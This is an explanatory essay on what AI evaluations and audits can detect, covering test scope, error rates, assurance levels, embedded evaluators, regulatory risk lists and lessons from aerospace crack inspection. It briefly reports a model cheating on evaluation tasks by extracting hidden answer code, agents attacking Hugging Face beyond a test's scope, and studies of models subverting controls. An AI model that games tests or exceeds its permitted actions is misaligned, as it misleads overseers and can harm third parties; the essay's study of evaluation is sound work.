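# What AI evaluations are expected to detect, and what their certification covers

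## What it means to certify a system by testing it

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and outside organisations evaluate some of them again. Other people then use the results to decide whether to release a model, insure it or buy it for a hospital. Most of them never saw the tests, and they need to know what they can justifiably conclude from a clean result. Engineers, accountants and lawyers have faced that problem for much longer with aircraft parts, company accounts and houses, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

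### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is the narrowest of the three, though people often use the words interchangeably. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026), short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tested the model on five tasks. METR had 10 business days of access through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend.

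In an audit, an independent party checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard. Auditors may run evaluations, but they also read records and interview staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. It proposes that auditors of the most advanced developers do both, with access to non-public information.

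SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It is reviewing the company's written case about risk, which could be a bad one even if every test score in it were correct. Whether such a review amounts to a full audit depends on the standard behind it, and Brundage and colleagues stress that auditing requires meaningful safety and security standards.

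A certification is a formal statement that a particular system met stated requirements under stated conditions. Some AI certificates already exist, but they may not cover what a buyer expects. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The standard requires policies, risk assessments and clear lines of responsibility, among other things. The certificate therefore covers Anthropic's management system, not the behaviour of any particular Claude model.

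### What the examiners looked for, how hard, and in what

A reader of a certificate or clean test report needs to know what the examiners looked for, how hard they looked and what they tested. Brundage and colleagues give an example that includes all three, in which hypothetical auditors report that a three-week evaluation through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

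The auditors looked for reliable help with novel attacks, so their finding does not cover occasional help or help with well-known attacks. They spent three weeks sending requests and reading answers, and did not retrain the model or inspect its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. They examined one system, which may differ from the version that customers later use. Shortening the finding to "no dangerous cyber capability found" removes all of these limits and makes the claim much broader.

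The time available for an evaluation also limits its scope. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. SecureBio got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Two clean reports on biological risk could therefore look alike even though one team had checked far less than the other.

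Mistakes about what was tested are harder to spot. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part as if it were the whole. An evaluator might test a model by itself and then draw conclusions about the product, which adds search tools, stored memory and filters. Or a team might examine the public product thoroughly while the developer's staff use a version with fewer restrictions.

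### Misses and false alarms

Evaluators can make two kinds of error. They can fail to report a defect or capability that is present (a miss, or false negative), or they can report one that is absent (a false alarm, or false positive). A miss may harm users and bystanders, while a false alarm leads a developer to delay or restrict a model unnecessarily. Evaluators who require less evidence before reporting a defect or capability will miss less but raise more false alarms, so they need a better test to reduce both errors at once.

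How reliable a clean test result is depends partly on how common the dangerous capability is among the models tested. Suppose a test detects the capability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10% of the models that do not. If 10 models in 1,000 have the capability, the test detects nine and misses one. It also passes 891 harmless models, so only one clean result in 892 is wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 have it, the same test misses 50 and correctly passes 450, so one clean result in ten is wrong. For a new kind of AI capability, nobody has a good figure for how common it is.

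Evaluators sometimes cannot tell which error they are about to make. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Evaluators who score such a run as a success may credit the model with a skill it lacks, but if they score it as a failure, they may miss that the model could have solved the task honestly. METR reported that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

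The law of sale calls a defect patent if a reasonable inspection would reveal it and latent if it would not, so an inspector who misses a latent defect is not at fault. A buyer who walks through a house should notice a hole in the ceiling, but cannot be expected to find rot in a beam behind finished brickwork, because no seller would let a visitor take the wall apart. The distinction affects who bears the loss. It also sets a standard for the inspection, because whether a defect is latent depends on the tools and access an inspector could reasonably have had.

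The range of defects that AI testing can be expected to detect changes quickly. A model that writes working attack code on plain request has a defect that standard tests will expose. Another model may write such code only after skilled elicitation, which uses prompts, tools, computing time or further training to bring out a model's full capability. Brundage and colleagues expect a few weeks of testing, mostly through an API, to catch the first defect but not the second. With more time and permission to retrain the model, the same evaluators may well be able to detect the second defect, which would then no longer be latent.

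### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants grade how much confidence readers may place in their conclusions. For limited assurance, an accountant mostly questions management and compares figures to find anything odd, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to sway a reader's decisions. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers much more evidence, such as by tracing transactions to documents and asking banks to confirm balances, then gives an opinion that the accounts are right in all material respects. International auditing standards describe reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, so an accountant who provides it can still miss a material error.

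The wording matters because a negative conclusion can follow from very little work. An accountant who opened no ledgers could truthfully say that nothing had come to light. "We found no evidence of this capability" has the same form, so readers can't judge how much it means without knowing what the evaluators did. Brundage and colleagues use "limited assurance" for the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, at which auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. In January 2026 they described this level as the peak of current practice in AI, though they acknowledge that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit.

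### Why testing cannot show that nothing is wrong

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence. His example was a machine that multiplies two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 million billion, would take more than 10,000 years. Any practical test would cover a tiny fraction of the pairs and miss a wrong answer among the rest. Dijkstra concluded that programmers should reason from a program's structure to show that it is correct.

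That approach is mostly unavailable for a large language model. Its inputs are texts of almost any length and content, so the untested share is far greater than for Dijkstra's multiplier. Nobody has defined "does not help with a weapon" as exactly as multiplication is defined, so a proof would have no equally exact definition to check the model against. Developers also produce the model's behaviour through training, without writing out the steps behind it.

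Engineers can also assume that some bugs will survive and limit what those bugs can do. A relief valve on a boiler opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. A watchdog timer restarts a controller that has stopped responding, whether or not anyone finds out why. With such devices, an engineer can claim that a certain kind of fault cannot do more than a certain amount of damage, which is more modest than claiming there is no fault. The modest claim is often easier to check, because the engineer needs to test only the protective device.

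AI developers build barriers, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and sealed environments that keep a model off the open internet, but these can have defects. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not call for such an attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also examine versions of a system without its guardrails, to learn how bad the worst case would be if the guardrails failed.

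### The promise of embedded evaluators

These questions became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when the leading developers began to offer outside evaluation as a main reason to trust them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with ongoing access like an employee's. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt the approach. Six companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in a voluntary White House accord. Yet evaluators were telling NPR that their results may not generalize well. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. He still saw some value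 in the work, and said there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal.

Embedding evaluators inside a company changes how closely they can look and what they can examine. Amodei wants them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask for evaluators to have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, full editorial control, and no payment that depends on their findings.

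Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets much of this. NDTV reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

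The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement on those points.

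OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in one large training run, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects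 to deepen the relationships over time.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems the most serious gap. It is the first task on Amodei's list, and good results from all four assessments would leave it unanswered. When NPR spoke to evaluators, no law required developers to use third-party evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended that large developers do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators.

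## How the list of things to be found is set

A developer might fear that criminals will use its model to attack a water company. No test measures that risk directly, so evaluators have to turn it into something they can score by choosing a risk category, a threat scenario, a capability threshold, a measurable indicator and a pass mark. Each choice leaves some dangers out, and someone who reads only the final score will not know which ones.

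### From a feared harm to a test item

The water company can serve as a worked example, with invented figures. Its risk falls under cyber offence, an existing category in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can follow this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as working group chairs. Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out or much more damaging.

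Evaluators cannot test a category this broad, so they write a threat scenario that names an attacker, a target and a route to the harm. The Code requires developers who sign it to write scenarios for each risk they identify, in whatever number and level of detail is "appropriate". Suppose the evaluators choose five criminals with ordinary programming skills and no experience of industrial equipment, who want to shut off a town's water and demand a ransom. This scenario leaves out a foreign intelligence service, which would need less help from a model and could do more with it, and an angry employee who already has the passwords.

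The capability threshold is the ability a model would need to make the scenario much more likely. The evaluators set it by asking what the criminals lack. Suppose they decide that the hard part is getting from an office computer to the equipment that controls the pumps. They then set the threshold at a model that can do this without expert guidance. If the hard part is actually collecting the ransom without being caught, they will measure a skill that makes little difference.

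Nobody will let a model attack a working water company, so the evaluators need an indicator they can observe safely. They build 40 simulated networks and count how many the model gets through within a fixed time and budget. The simulation may lack the alarms and staff of a real utility, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The evaluators may also give the model worse tools than a criminal would, which would make it look safer.

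The pass mark is the score at which the developer treats the threshold as reached. Here the developer sets it at 20%, and the model gets through six networks, or 15%. A business would not buy an assistant that fails 85% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of success, ten attempts would give about an 80% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would be less independent than that, and the defenders might notice the early failures. Still, a pass mark suited to a commercial product would be far too high here.

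The same 15% can also come from two very different models. One might beat the same six networks every time and never beat the other 34. Another might beat any of the 40 about one time in seven, so that none is safe from an attacker who keeps trying. An evaluator who runs each test once cannot tell these models apart. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The same AI agent often produced different outcomes when given the same task under identical conditions. The comment is mainly about whether customers can depend on such agents, but the finding matters at least as much for dangerous capabilities.

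### What evaluators should write down before they test

Evaluators can make these choices visible by recording them in advance. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer runs and scores. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators following the draft should specify how they intend to use the results and what capability, or "construct", they are measuring. They should also document whether each benchmark measures that construct directly or through a proxy.

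For the water company, the evaluators might write that the result will decide whether the model needs extra safeguards before release. The construct would be the model's ability to get from an office computer to the pump controls without help, and the simulated networks would be a proxy for real ones. Writing this down first makes it harder to redefine the construct later. Otherwise, a team that saw a score of 30% might decide that it had only meant to test attacks on well-defended networks.

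The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, has since built on the draft. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that they acknowledge what they have excluded and measure the parts of a compound skill separately. In the example, they would have to state that they did not test whether the model could trick an employee into giving up a password, and they would score finding a weakness separately from exploiting it.

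The guide warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. A computer can check whether a model reached a simulated pump controller. It is much harder to score automatically whether the model's explanations would help five criminals who had got stuck, although the scenario may depend on that. Studies of how much a model helps real people could measure this better, but they are outside the guide's scope, as are tests of safeguards and of AI agents working through long tasks. The International Network notes that many of its practices still apply to agents.

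NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the International Network's guide, published in July, still links to the initial public draft. In August NIST (2026) opened comments on a separate draft, NIST AI 200-2, until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. AI 200-2 covers many kinds of AI system and does not replace AI 800-2.

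### The European list

NIST's draft covers how to state an objective but leaves the choice of objective to the evaluator. The European Code goes further and names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier to design or acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
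- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also search for further risks. The Code gives them five broad types to start from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples range from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and harm to animals. A developer considers these, together with information about its own model and similar ones, and decides which of them amount to systemic risks. It must examine the four named risks regardless of its own view of them.

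For each systemic risk, signatories must evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. They must complete a full assessment before they put the model on the EU market and run lighter tests at set points throughout its life. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody expected. When signatories try to draw out what the model can do, they must match the skill of the attackers in their scenarios. They must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. A signatory that searches early and finds no qualified evaluators may go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

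The developer still largely chooses the capability threshold and pass mark. The Code requires measurable "systemic risk tiers", defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must estimate when it expects to have a model that reaches that tier. For risks outside the four, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Measurable tiers seem much easier to write for cyberattacks than for manipulation. Evaluators can count the simulated networks that a model breaks into. They can also measure whether it changes people's minds in a conversation, but the feared harm is to a whole population or a handful of powerful people, and an experiment with a few hundred volunteers is weak evidence about either. A developer could meet a requirement for measurable tiers with a precise number that is a poor guide to the danger.

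### Company lists, state lists and the gaps between them

American states have adopted a shorter list. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's amended RAISE Act is much the same, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of both laws.

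These laws specify the kinds of harm but let each developer set its own capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so an incident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic in California but fall well below the scale OpenAI uses.

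| Risk | EU Code | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Tracked, with thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named | Under study, without thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Tracked, with thresholds |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as evading the control of the developer or user | Self-improvement tracked; other parts under study |
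| Large-scale manipulation | Named | Not named | Not tracked |
| Emotional dependence and self-harm | Left to the developer's own search | Not named | Not tracked |
| Everyday errors, such as wrong medical advice | Left to the developer's own search | Not named | Not tracked |

Even where two lists share an entry, they may not cover the same event. California's entry for cyberattacks applies to a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. The criminals at the water company would be directing the model themselves, so their attack might not count, however many people it hurt. The European definition would clearly cover it, because that definition includes help given to malicious people.

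The last two rows of the table are the clearest gaps, since no list guarantees that anyone will test for those harms. A chatbot that leaves a million users slightly more isolated may never cause a single incident with 50 casualties. The European search for further risks could identify this harm, because public mental health is among its examples. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could reasonably reply that much weaker chatbots also make people dependent on them.

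Brundage and colleagues propose a wider list for auditors: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as false medical information, information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, which include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. They also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria, so that a developer cannot hide an awkward risk by leaving it off its own list. That seems right to me for independence, but it would leave auditors with a lot to cover in limited time.

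The Code mentions collusion and conflict between AI models as possible sources of risk, but each signatory assesses its own model. None of the three lists in the table appears to make anyone responsible for testing how models from rival companies interact.

### Who has to prove what

Once a threshold is set, someone has to decide how to treat a model when the evidence is unclear. Under one rule, the model counts as having crossed the threshold only if evaluators have shown that it has the capability. Under the opposite rule, it counts as having crossed unless they can rule the capability out.

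The two rules lead to different conclusions in the water company test. The model succeeded on six of 40 networks, or 15%, and the threshold is 20%. With so few networks, the usual 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 29%. The evaluators have therefore shown neither that the rate is at least 20% nor that it is lower. Under the first rule, the model counts as below the threshold, but under the stricter rule they must treat it as dangerous. With 60 successes on 400 networks, the interval would narrow to about 12% to 19%, and they could rule out a rate of 20% on networks of this kind. They would still have to argue that the simulation was realistic and that they had measured the model's best performance.

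OpenAI used the language of the stricter rule in August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capability. This claim is much weaker than saying Astra had the capability, but it can justify the same precautions. In the April 2025 framework, one way to reach the Critical level was to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human help. Evaluators could hardly demonstrate that in full without attacking such systems, so a company that waited for proof might not get it until a real attack happened.

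Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model needed them. The company was concerned about the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said it could no longer clearly rule out the relevant capability as it had for earlier models.

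The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to test well. If a capability is treated as present only when somebody has shown it, a developer that tests badly is less likely to face restrictions. If it is treated as present until somebody has ruled it out, poor testing leaves the restrictions in place, and the developer has a reason to pay for better tests. This is the strongest argument for the stricter rule, at least where missing a capability could lead to many deaths.

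The rule has drawbacks, though. Evaluators may never rule out a capability in a very capable model, because it passes all the tests they have. Every new model would then land in the top category, which would no longer help anyone tell a worrying model from an alarming one. Restrictions also keep a model from people with good uses for it, such as engineers looking for flaws in the water company's own software. And a developer might decide that it is cheaper to accept the label than to find out whether the model deserves it, so precautions would be taken with very little learned about the model.

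The Code puts the burden mostly on the developer but doesn't require certainty. A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that takes into account that the tests may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, that earlier assessments of the same kind may have proved wrong, and that people may get around the safeguards. The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, and the developer makes the first judgement about its own model.

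### Looking for hazards and looking for broken commitments

So far, the examiner has been looking for hazards in the system. An examiner can also check whether the developer kept its promises, and may find a hazard or a broken promise without the other. Suppose the developer has promised to run the water company test before every release. Skipping it on a small, harmless model would break the promise without creating a hazard. The developer could also run the test as promised and still miss the hazard in a model that is dangerous mainly because it can talk employees out of their passwords.

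The Code requires signatories to assess, at least once a year after release, whether their safety framework's processes suit the risks (adequacy) and whether they did what the framework says (adherence). Signatories carry out this assessment themselves.

Illinois assigns a similar check to an outsider. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, but this slightly overstates the law, which has the auditor examine the developer's compliance and does not clearly require new tests of a model.

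According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls and governance, and identifies material deviations from the law's requirements. Developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so breaking a commitment in a framework can also breach the Act. The auditor is therefore looking for departures from the Act and the developer's framework. The law addresses hazards less directly, by requiring frameworks that provide for assessing catastrophic risks, mitigating them and using third-party evaluators.

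The two searches may be hard to keep separate. An auditor can't decide whether a developer really applied measures against catastrophic risk without some view of whether those measures work. Cooley expects AI audits to involve judgements about model safety and the actual effectiveness of safeguards, which would take auditors well beyond checking documents. The firm also warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits and investigations. That gives developers a reason to prefer a narrow reading of the auditor's task, which the phrase "substantially complied" allows.

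The public will have to wait to see which reading is adopted. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. These developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Cooley, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require an equivalent audit.

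Two California bills approached the problem differently in their 2025 texts. SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and would have given developers of certified products a defence against some injury claims. Such a certifier has to look for hazards, because it vouches for the product and would be of little use if it checked only the developer's promises. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Its rules were more about who may audit and how auditors behave than about what they must find.

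The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is looser than any of these. Its signatories may choose between outside auditors and evaluators, so a company could claim to have complied by having an auditor check its internal procedures or by having an evaluator attack its newest model. A buyer who hears that a developer has passed an outside examination under the accord therefore can't assume that the examiners tested the model.

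## How small a defect must be found

Examiners who know what to look for still have to decide how small a defect they need to find. Aerospace engineers worked out an answer for cracks in metal about fifty years ago. No inspection finds every crack, so they establish a size that inspectors find reliably, called the detection threshold, and design each part to survive with any smaller crack. An inspector who misses a crack well below the threshold has therefore done nothing wrong.

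### The chance of finding a crack

Inspectors have several ways to look for cracks without damaging a part. They can X-ray it, send ultrasound through the metal, or spread a fluorescent liquid called penetrant over the surface and see where it has seeped in. They can also use an eddy current probe, which induces a small electric current in the metal and shows where a crack disturbs it.

None of these methods has a sharp cut-off. Two cracks of the same length may differ in how tightly they have closed, so an inspector may find one and miss the other. Engineers therefore plot the probability of detection against crack size. They give inspectors specimens with cracks of known size, record each hit and miss, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is the standard handbook for this work. The customary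 curve for hit-or-miss results is

log (p / (1 − p)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> log a

Here a is the size of the crack and p is the probability of finding it. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of detection, or the number of hits for each miss. Engineers fit b<sub>0</sub> and b<sub>1</sub> to the data. Under this equation, every doubling of crack size multiplies the odds by the same amount.

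Suppose inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks, and b<sub>1</sub> is 4. Doubling the crack size then multiplies the odds of detection by 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. At 2 mm the odds are 16 to 1 and inspectors find 94% of cracks, while at 0.5 mm they find 6%. They find 90% at about 1.7 mm and 99% at about 3.2 mm. A designer who wants 99% detection instead of 90% therefore has to allow for cracks almost twice as long.

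The curve is a convenient description with no deeper physical basis. The Department of Defense calls taking the logarithm of defect size more a habit than prudent modelling. In one of its worked examples, the same hits and misses give a threshold of 5.0 mm without the logarithm and 5.3 mm with it. The department cautions engineers against trying different formulas until one gives a small threshold.

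It also points out that a perfect inspection would find every crack above the dangerous size and pass everything below it. Metal is full of harmless scratches and irregularities, and if an inspection flagged them all, nobody could tell from the results which parts to reject.

Engineers usually summarise the curve with one crack size, called a90/95. The "90" means that inspectors find 90% of cracks of that size. The "95" is a confidence level. Engineers estimate the curve from a limited number of cracks, so their best estimate of the 90% size will be too small about half the time, and they add a margin to it. If they repeated the experiment many times, the estimate with the margin would be at least as large as the true 90% size in 95% of the repeats.

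### Finding 29 cracks out of 29

Fitting a whole curve takes many cracks of different sizes. NASA commonly uses a smaller test to check one inspector at one crack size. The inspector examines 29 cracks of about the same size, mixed with specimens that have no crack, and passes only by finding all 29.

If an inspector finds 90% of such cracks, and each attempt is independent, the chance of finding 29 in a row is 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 0.047. An inspector who finds fewer than 90% has an even smaller chance, and so will pass less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. With 28 cracks the chance would be 0.052, just over the 5% limit, which is why the test requires 29.

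Good inspectors often fail this test. One who finds 95% of cracks will pass only about 23% of the time, and one who finds 99% will still fail about one time in four. According to *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022), an inspector who misses one crack can extend the test to 46 cracks and pass by finding 45. On its own, a 45-out-of-46 test also keeps the chance of a wrong pass just below 5%. But an inspector who starts with 29 cracks and extends the test only after a miss has two ways to pass. For someone who finds exactly 90% of cracks, the combined chance of passing is about 7%, so the real confidence is about 93%.

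The blank specimens prevent an inspector from passing by reporting a crack every time. Tests of AI evaluators need the same safeguard, because an evaluator who called every model dangerous would get full marks on a test made up entirely of dangerous models.

### Designing for the crack that inspectors missed

Even with a good a90/95, inspections miss one in ten cracks at the threshold size. Engineers account for these missed cracks through damage tolerance. According to *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022), the designer assumes that the part contains the largest crack that most qualified inspectors might miss, in the worst place and at the worst angle. The designer then calculates how fast that crack would grow under the loads the part will carry.

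Under the Space Shuttle's 1974 fracture control plan, if a part's failure could destroy the vehicle, analysts assumed it had a crack at the standard threshold and calculated how long it would last. A part calculated to last more than four service lifetimes needed only the standard inspection, unless it was a pressure vessel. For pressure vessels and parts that fell short, analysts assumed a smaller crack, and inspectors had to demonstrate that they could find one that small.

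For a part that will be inspected again, the calculation also shows when the next inspection is due. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a 2 mm crack, and a crack that size takes 12,000 flights to become dangerous. A common rule for military aircraft sets inspections no more than half that time apart, which here means at least every 6,000 flights. A crack slightly too small to find today would still be well short of the dangerous size at the next inspection, and if inspectors missed it then, they would get another look by the time it became dangerous.

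Two inspections that each have a 90% chance of finding a crack leave a 1% chance of missing it both times only if the misses are independent. A crack that an inspector missed because it was tightly closed may still be closed at the next inspection, so the second inspection helps mainly because the crack has grown.

The phrase "largest crack that inspectors might miss" also needs some caution, because inspectors in the invented example above still miss 1% of cracks at 3.2 mm. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* notes that a very large crack may expel the penetrant and so be harder to see than a smaller one. It also stresses that an a90/95 applies only to the materials, settings and laboratory process used to measure it.

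### Where NASA's numbers came from

NASA publishes a table of standard crack sizes so that not every inspector has to take a test like the 29-crack one. Most of its designs for human spaceflight depend on this table. In 2022 Parker and colleagues tried to trace the numbers to their source and found that the standards cited no data. People who had worked on the early documents told them that some values came from a 1973 study, some from undocumented engineering judgement, and some from other, unidentified data.

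The 1973 study, by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell International, was the first of its kind. Two contractors grew 420 cracks in 164 aluminium panels, and between five and seven inspectors from three facilities examined them with each method. Bishop wanted to find the crack size at which 95% of inspectors would each achieve 90% detection with 95% confidence.

Bishop had too few cracks of any one size, so he grouped cracks of different sizes and credited the inspector with being able to find the smallest size in the group. One group ran from 0.4 mm to 4.5 mm deep, so the inspector's success with the deep cracks, which were easy to find, counted as evidence that he could find the shallow ones. For 9 of the 24 individual results, Bishop had to extrapolate because the inspector had never reached the required score.

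The cracks in these specimens were also unusually easy to find. The contractors had etched the panels with chemicals before the inspections, which opened up the cracks and made many of them visible to the naked eye up close. NASA's standard requires etching before a penetrant inspection but not before an X-ray. There were no specimens without cracks, so nobody could tell how often the inspectors reported cracks that weren't there.

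Bishop also misplaced a decimal point under a square root when he calculated the threshold for penetrant, and got a crack area of 6.2 mm² instead of 2.6 mm². When Parker and colleagues analysed the same data with modern methods, they got 5.6 mm², so his mistake had nearly cancelled out the optimism of his method. If someone had corrected the arithmetic but kept the method, designers would have assumed that inspectors could find cracks less than half the area of the smallest they could actually find.

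The other methods had no such luck. Parker and colleagues estimated the share of inspectors who would really achieve 90% detection, with 95% confidence, at the sizes in NASA's table:

| Inspection method | Short, deep cracks | Long, shallow cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrant | 95% | 51% |
| Eddy current | 85% | 17% |
| Ultrasound | 42% | 45% |
| X-ray | 50% (one figure for all shapes) | |

People in the field had believed that all these figures were about 95%. Even the new estimates are generous in one respect, because Parker and colleagues left out one penetrant inspector and one eddy current inspector whose results were much worse than the rest. The penetrant inspector's threshold was nine times that of the next worst. Excluding such a person from a typical figure may be reasonable, but an inspector like that may sometimes check a spacecraft.

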